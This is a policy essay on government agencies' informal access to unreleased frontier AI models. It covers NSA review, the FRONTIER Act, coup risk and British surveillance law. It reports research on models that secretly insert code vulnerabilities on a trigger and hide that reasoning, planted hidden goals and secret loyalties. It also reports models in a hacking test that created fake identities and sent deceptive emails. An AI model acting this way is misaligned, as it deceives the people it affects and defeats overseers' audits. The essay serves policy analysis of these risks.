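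Deletion is also hard to verify. An official can certify that the agency has erased a copy, but an inspector would have to trust that nobody made another. Neither NIST nor the White House has published a deadline for deletion, so an outsider can't tell when an agency has kept a copy too long.

If CAISI finds that a model can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack but doesn't publish the result, the public doesn't learn whether the developer fixed the problem or released the model anyway. Members of Congress don't learn this either unless they ask about that model. Secrecy makes sense for working attack methods, but not for the number of models tested, the general result or the date a developer fixed a flaw.

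### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA director's double role in the 2026 review weakens the review's credibility, because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Executive Order 14409 requires the director to consult other officials, but they are also in the executive branch, so consulting them does not provide outside validation.

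A threshold set too low would bring harmless models into the review and delay them, while a test that missed a dangerous ability would let a model through. A developer might suspect that a threshold was too low but could not contest it, and might never learn that a test had missed something. The federation also notes that no published criteria determine who may be a trusted partner, so an unsuccessful organization can't tell whether it failed on security, lacked an ally in government or was never considered.

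The NSA's expertise is a good argument for letting it write the test, but a weaker one for having nobody else check the scores.

### Exclusive capabilities and the risk of a coup

The most serious worry is about officials who have a capability that nobody else can match. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few leaders would need far less cooperation.

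Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make this more likely. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that others rely on. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They think a leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals once AI speeds up AI research, so a few people might command the equivalent of a huge expert workforce before anyone else had one. These people could be a company's executives, military officers or a head of state.

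Informal arrangements matter most for the risk that one group gets sole access to a powerful model. Anthropic did not name most of the organizations that first received Mythos Preview, including the NSA, so outsiders could not have listed everyone who had what was then an unusually strong hacking tool. Too many organizations had access for any one to have a monopoly, but an arrangement that gave fewer organizations a stronger model could stay just as hidden.

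One objection is that government access can spread power instead of concentrating it. If no agency could examine a new model, only the developer would know what it could do. Several agencies are supposed to take part in the 2026 review, and a scheme with many participants is harder to abuse in secret. But each additional holder of a dangerous model is another possible source of theft or misuse.

A good hacking model is also far from enough to control a country. Rival developers have usually been months behind the leader, and present systems can't replace an army or a civil service. But Davidson and colleagues are concerned with more capable systems, and arrangements made for weak technology can outlast it. The telegraph companies' 1945 terms, for example, stayed in place after computers replaced the sorting clerks.

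*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, begins with a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behavior failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, teams of auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

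Most outside auditors are in the same position as the team that failed. According to the commentary, the agencies that might do better all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president or their own leaders. The executive branch also controls much that developers need, including contracts, security approvals and export licenses for chips, so a developer may try to please it without being ordered to. In a version published in the foundation's newsletter, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest that a firm might bias its models in the hope of faster approval or an advantage in bidding.

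FAI claims that the access needed to verify a model is the same access through which officials could shape its behavior, but a tester who sends questions to a company's server can't alter the model. To plant a loyalty in the version that everyone uses, officials would need help from the developer's staff, any of whom could refuse or disclose the request. The claim is stronger for a copy on a government network, which an agency might retrain, though that would not affect the public's version. FAI does not describe a case in which officials obtained a biased model. Its precedent is instead the pressure on social media companies at issue in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

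Researchers who worry about secretly loyal AIs disagree about how hard the threat would be to stop. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that people can already train such loyalties into models with published weights in ways that evade auditors who only ask questions. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one private individual's views before answering some political questions, which people outside the company could notice. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

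FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The president also nominates that office's head, and a congressional commission may recommend candidates. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists a November hearing for Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland. The head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove them, so they have more protection than members of the civil liberties board had.

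## How could the access be made accountable?

The best argument for leaving these arrangements informal is speed. When CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Developers could warn officials about their progress on encryption without first working out which law covered the conversation. Writing rules takes far longer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue the first regulations.

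Once a rule exists, though, officials can follow it quickly. Under FISA, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days. A rule for AI access could similarly let officials request access by phone and file the paperwork a few days later, which would avoid the delay of getting permission first.

Accountability rules can easily damage candor. An engineer will say more about a model's weaknesses to a trusted official than in a document that a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer might read. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies that someone could later subpoena the reports of flaws they send to the government's new clearinghouse. The firm thought the 2015 law on sharing threat information might protect them, but only for exchanges the law covers. Publishing minutes would make such conversations useless, but they could stay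 private under a duty to publish which agencies take part and what they may do with what they learn.

Trade secrets and classified methods need protection too, but mostly from the release of particular details. Governments already publish contracts with passages blacked out, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their reports if they explained what kind of material they removed and why.

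The freedom to adjust is the hardest advantage to keep. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce official could raise that number but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. The NSA's director can revise a classified threshold at any time. Rules about what an agency does with a model go out of date more slowly. For example, a requirement to delete the agency's copy after a review would still make sense for next year's models.

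### Publish the framework, keep the threshold secret

The easiest reform would be to publish the 2026 review framework without the classified hacking tests. Companies, Congress and the public could then read which models it covers, who sees them, how long the government keeps them and whether the NSA may use them for anything besides the review. Ropes & Gray expected that foreign developers could worry their home governments by handing a model to an American intelligence agency. Those developers could cite a published limit on the model's use in response.

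Officials would lose some freedom to make different deals with different companies and would face more argument over vague terms such as "state-of-the-art". They might also have to settle questions they would rather leave open, such as whether employees lose access to a model during the 30 days. These drawbacks are modest for a document that is already unclassified.

The White House is the main opponent of publishing the framework, and had not released the text by early December despite the coalition letter asking for it. Even a published framework would be hard to enforce, because Executive Order 14409 gives nobody rights against the government. But a company or an inspector general could at least compare an agency's actions with its promises.

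### Outside assessors and criteria for trusted partners

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors for the government's model review. They would come from federally funded research centers, which are nonprofit institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, as well as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

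Separately, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so a power company that was turned down could see which requirement it had not met.

The assessors could catch mistakes in the government's tests. The federation admits that they would add time and expense, but thinks both are manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

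These assessors depend on the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing works mainly for the NSA, so asking it to check the NSA's judgment would not reassure a skeptical developer. An assessor that answered to Congress, such as the one the Foundation for American Innovation wants, would be more independent but would take longer to set up. Adding assessors would also give more people access to an unreleased model. The federation's plan would improve the tests but would not limit what the NSA does with a model afterward.

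The NSA has the most obvious reason to resist sharing the job. Neither change had become public policy by December, though officials could adopt both without Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act's civilian oversight

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of rules for frontier developers. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire auditors each year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to assess them at least every six months.

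The bill would make the most difference when the government wants to stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to explain the danger in writing. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

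Commerce did none of this when it restricted Anthropic's models in June with a private letter. But the bill might not have stopped that letter. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Commerce could say it was enforcing export law for a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign intelligence services.

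The bill does much less about informal access. No section regulates what security agencies may ask for or what they may do with a model. Several definitions also leave such access out:

- Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a government test would not trigger the developer's public report.
- Catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a developer would not have to assess the danger of an agency's own hacking.
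- The outside assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry, but the bill has no similar test for independence from security agencies.

There is one useful exception. If a developer deployed a new model to the NSA under a secrecy agreement, it could delay its public report until the model's first ordinary release but would have to send the report to the under secretary right away. A civilian official would then know about something like the NSA's early use of Mythos, though the public might not, because the bill allows national security redactions and exempts the outside assessors' reports from FOIA.

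Opposition has come from different directions. In March the White House said that Congress should not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft behind the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, a provision aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters include the Alliance for a Better Future, which called the bill "a serious step forward" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

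Congress had not passed HB 9925 by early December, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Binding safeguards had stalled more generally. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A narrower bill by Obernolte would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IAPP reported that the June draft would have given the center $100 million a year. A legal mandate would make it harder for an administration to move the center's work to the White House without telling anyone, but it would not by itself limit which agencies join the tests.

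### Written records and expiry dates

A modest rule would cover the quiet arrangements that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Whenever a developer gave a security agency access to a model or special technical help, both sides would keep a short record of the people involved, the model version, the purpose, any agencies that might receive the results, and the end date. A named official would have to sign again to extend the access.

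An expiry date makes somebody decide whether an arrangement should continue. The telegraph arrangement shows why this matters, since it ran for decades without anyone renewing it.

Testers would also have a clearer idea of who was responsible for a model while they were testing it. Nolan reported that in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while the British institute was testing their hacking ability. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and afterward it was adding network controls and live monitoring. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it would not require the same of government testers.

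Keeping records takes work, and a file showing who holds a reduced-safeguard model would be valuable to a spy. Officials and engineers who dislike paperwork may also avoid it by calling a meeting a chat. The record-keeping rule would therefore work best if it applied to things that leave a trace anyway, such as an account, a copy of the weights or an engineer's posting to a military unit. It would probably miss brief advice given over the phone.

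The White House framework reportedly requires access logs, so the government has accepted part of the rule for one program. The FRONTIER Act would not extend that part to other programs. An agency or a developer could adopt the rule on its own. A developer could do so by refusing to open an account for an official unless the account has a purpose and an end date.

### Counting what nobody has to report

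Congress could ask for a regular report on how many unreleased models each agency had used, for how long, and whether any agency had used one for a purpose other than testing. The intelligence committees could receive the classified details, and the public could see the totals. The attorney general already reports yearly on emergency disclosures, and the FRONTIER Act would require reports every six months on emergency orders. A small total might reveal that a particular developer was involved, but reporting a range would prevent that, as it does for national security demands. None of the main bills of 2026 includes such a report, and even with one, Congress would depend on agencies to count honestly.

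Companies could publish more without waiting for a law. A useful transparency report would include the number of users the company reported to the police on its own initiative, and how many of those reports it later learned were mistaken. It could also give the number of government bodies with access to unreleased models. Secrecy agreements might prevent a company from naming these bodies, but a total would still help.

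Publishing the number of reports made to the police would reveal little to a dangerous user, since the total doesn't show what triggers a report. The companies would probably object that it could embarrass them, because a high number would look like surveillance and a low one would invite blame after the next attack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such a count, and the FRONTIER Act would not require one. The bill would require a call to law enforcement within 24 hours when a "critical safety incident" threatened lives, but that term mainly covers stolen model weights, loss of control and similar events, not a user's threats.

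### Britain's move from secret directions to statute

British governments have already moved access from secret practice into public law, first for the police. In the 1970s the Post Office, which ran the telephone network, gave the police records of the numbers people dialed when they asked, though it was not legally required to. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights found that the practice violated the right to private life, because no legal rules governed when the Post Office should hand over records.

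That same year, Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act. Under section 94, a minister could direct a telecom company to do what national security required and forbid it to tell anyone. Directions needed no judge's approval and had no expiry date. Ministers were supposed to show Parliament each direction unless they thought this would harm national security.

Companies had to obey section 94 directions, so this was not informal access in the sense used here. Britain's experience is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about voluntary help. But the secret directions had many of the same weaknesses as the American arrangements. GCHQ used them from 2001, and the security service MI5 from 2005, to collect records of people's communications in bulk. The public learned this on November 4, 2015, when Home Secretary Theresa May announced it while presenting a draft law. The office that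 inspected interception had begun to review the directions that year and found no comprehensive central record of them.

Once the government had admitted the practice, a court could examine it. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled that the bulk collection had breached the right to privacy until May's announcement, because supervision had been inadequate and the public could not have known the rules. In 2018 it found that many of GCHQ's directions had been unlawful because the foreign secretary had signed them in such broad terms that GCHQ, rather than the foreign secretary, chose the data.

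The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced section 94. A minister who wants bulk records now needs a senior judge's approval for a warrant, which lasts six months. A commissioner inspects the agencies and publishes a yearly report with figures on the warrants. Before Parliament voted, David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined secret evidence on the bulk powers and published his finding that there was a proven need for most of them. These checks were possible only because officials had stopped denying that the collection existed.

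Ministers can still give companies notices requiring them to assist the agencies or to maintain the technical ability to do so. A judge must approve each notice, but a company may not reveal it without permission, and customers and legislators don't learn which companies have one.

The powers also grew. The 2016 Act let ministers order companies to keep records, for up to a year, of the internet services their customers used, and it extended technical capability notices beyond interception. Amendments in 2024 required companies to leave existing access in place while they contested a notice, and let ministers demand advance warning of planned product changes.

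In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted iCloud data, including that of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers and challenged the order. In April the tribunal hearing the case refused the Home Office's request to keep the case's existence secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported a second order, issued in September and limited to British users.

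Apple could challenge the demand at a tribunal, and newspapers could explain it by citing a published law. Under section 94, a similar direction might have stayed secret for a decade. But the public learned of both orders from leaks, and ministers got the power to make the demand from the same law that gave Apple its hearing.

### Would a law enlarge the access?

Critics of legislation can point to Britain and to several American bills. On September 18, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies can now decline to give such access. Mills mentions no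 limits on what the NSA could do with the models.

Another bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory but assign it to the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026. The Energy Department knows a great deal about weapons and, unlike the NSA, doesn't specialize in breaking into foreign networks. But it is hardly a purely civilian alternative, because it runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

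The worry about entrenchment is justified. Congress widened section 702 in 2024 to cover more kinds of company, and agencies rarely give up a power once they have built programs around it. A law can also make a practice look settled. Until 2015, British officials defending the use of section 94 in court would have had to explain a secret practice, but afterward they could cite an act of Parliament.

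One reply is that a legal duty gives a company a reason to go to court. Yahoo and Apple both challenged orders they received, while a company that agrees to an informal request has nothing to challenge. This protection is limited, since Yahoo lost and could not discuss the case for years. A law that Congress has to renew offers better protection. Section 702 lapsed because Congress did not renew it, and its supporters now have to argue for it again.

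A stronger reply is that Congress can regulate voluntary access without making it compulsory, as it did for emergency disclosures in the Stored Communications Act. A similar law for AI models could leave developers free to refuse the NSA but require a record, an end date and limits on use whenever they agreed. This would do little for a company that fears punishment for refusing. Such a company needs protection like the proposed ban on blacklisting American suppliers over contract terms. But the law would avoid the main danger of the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, which is that the NSA would gain a right to every powerful model before anyone had settled what it may do with them.
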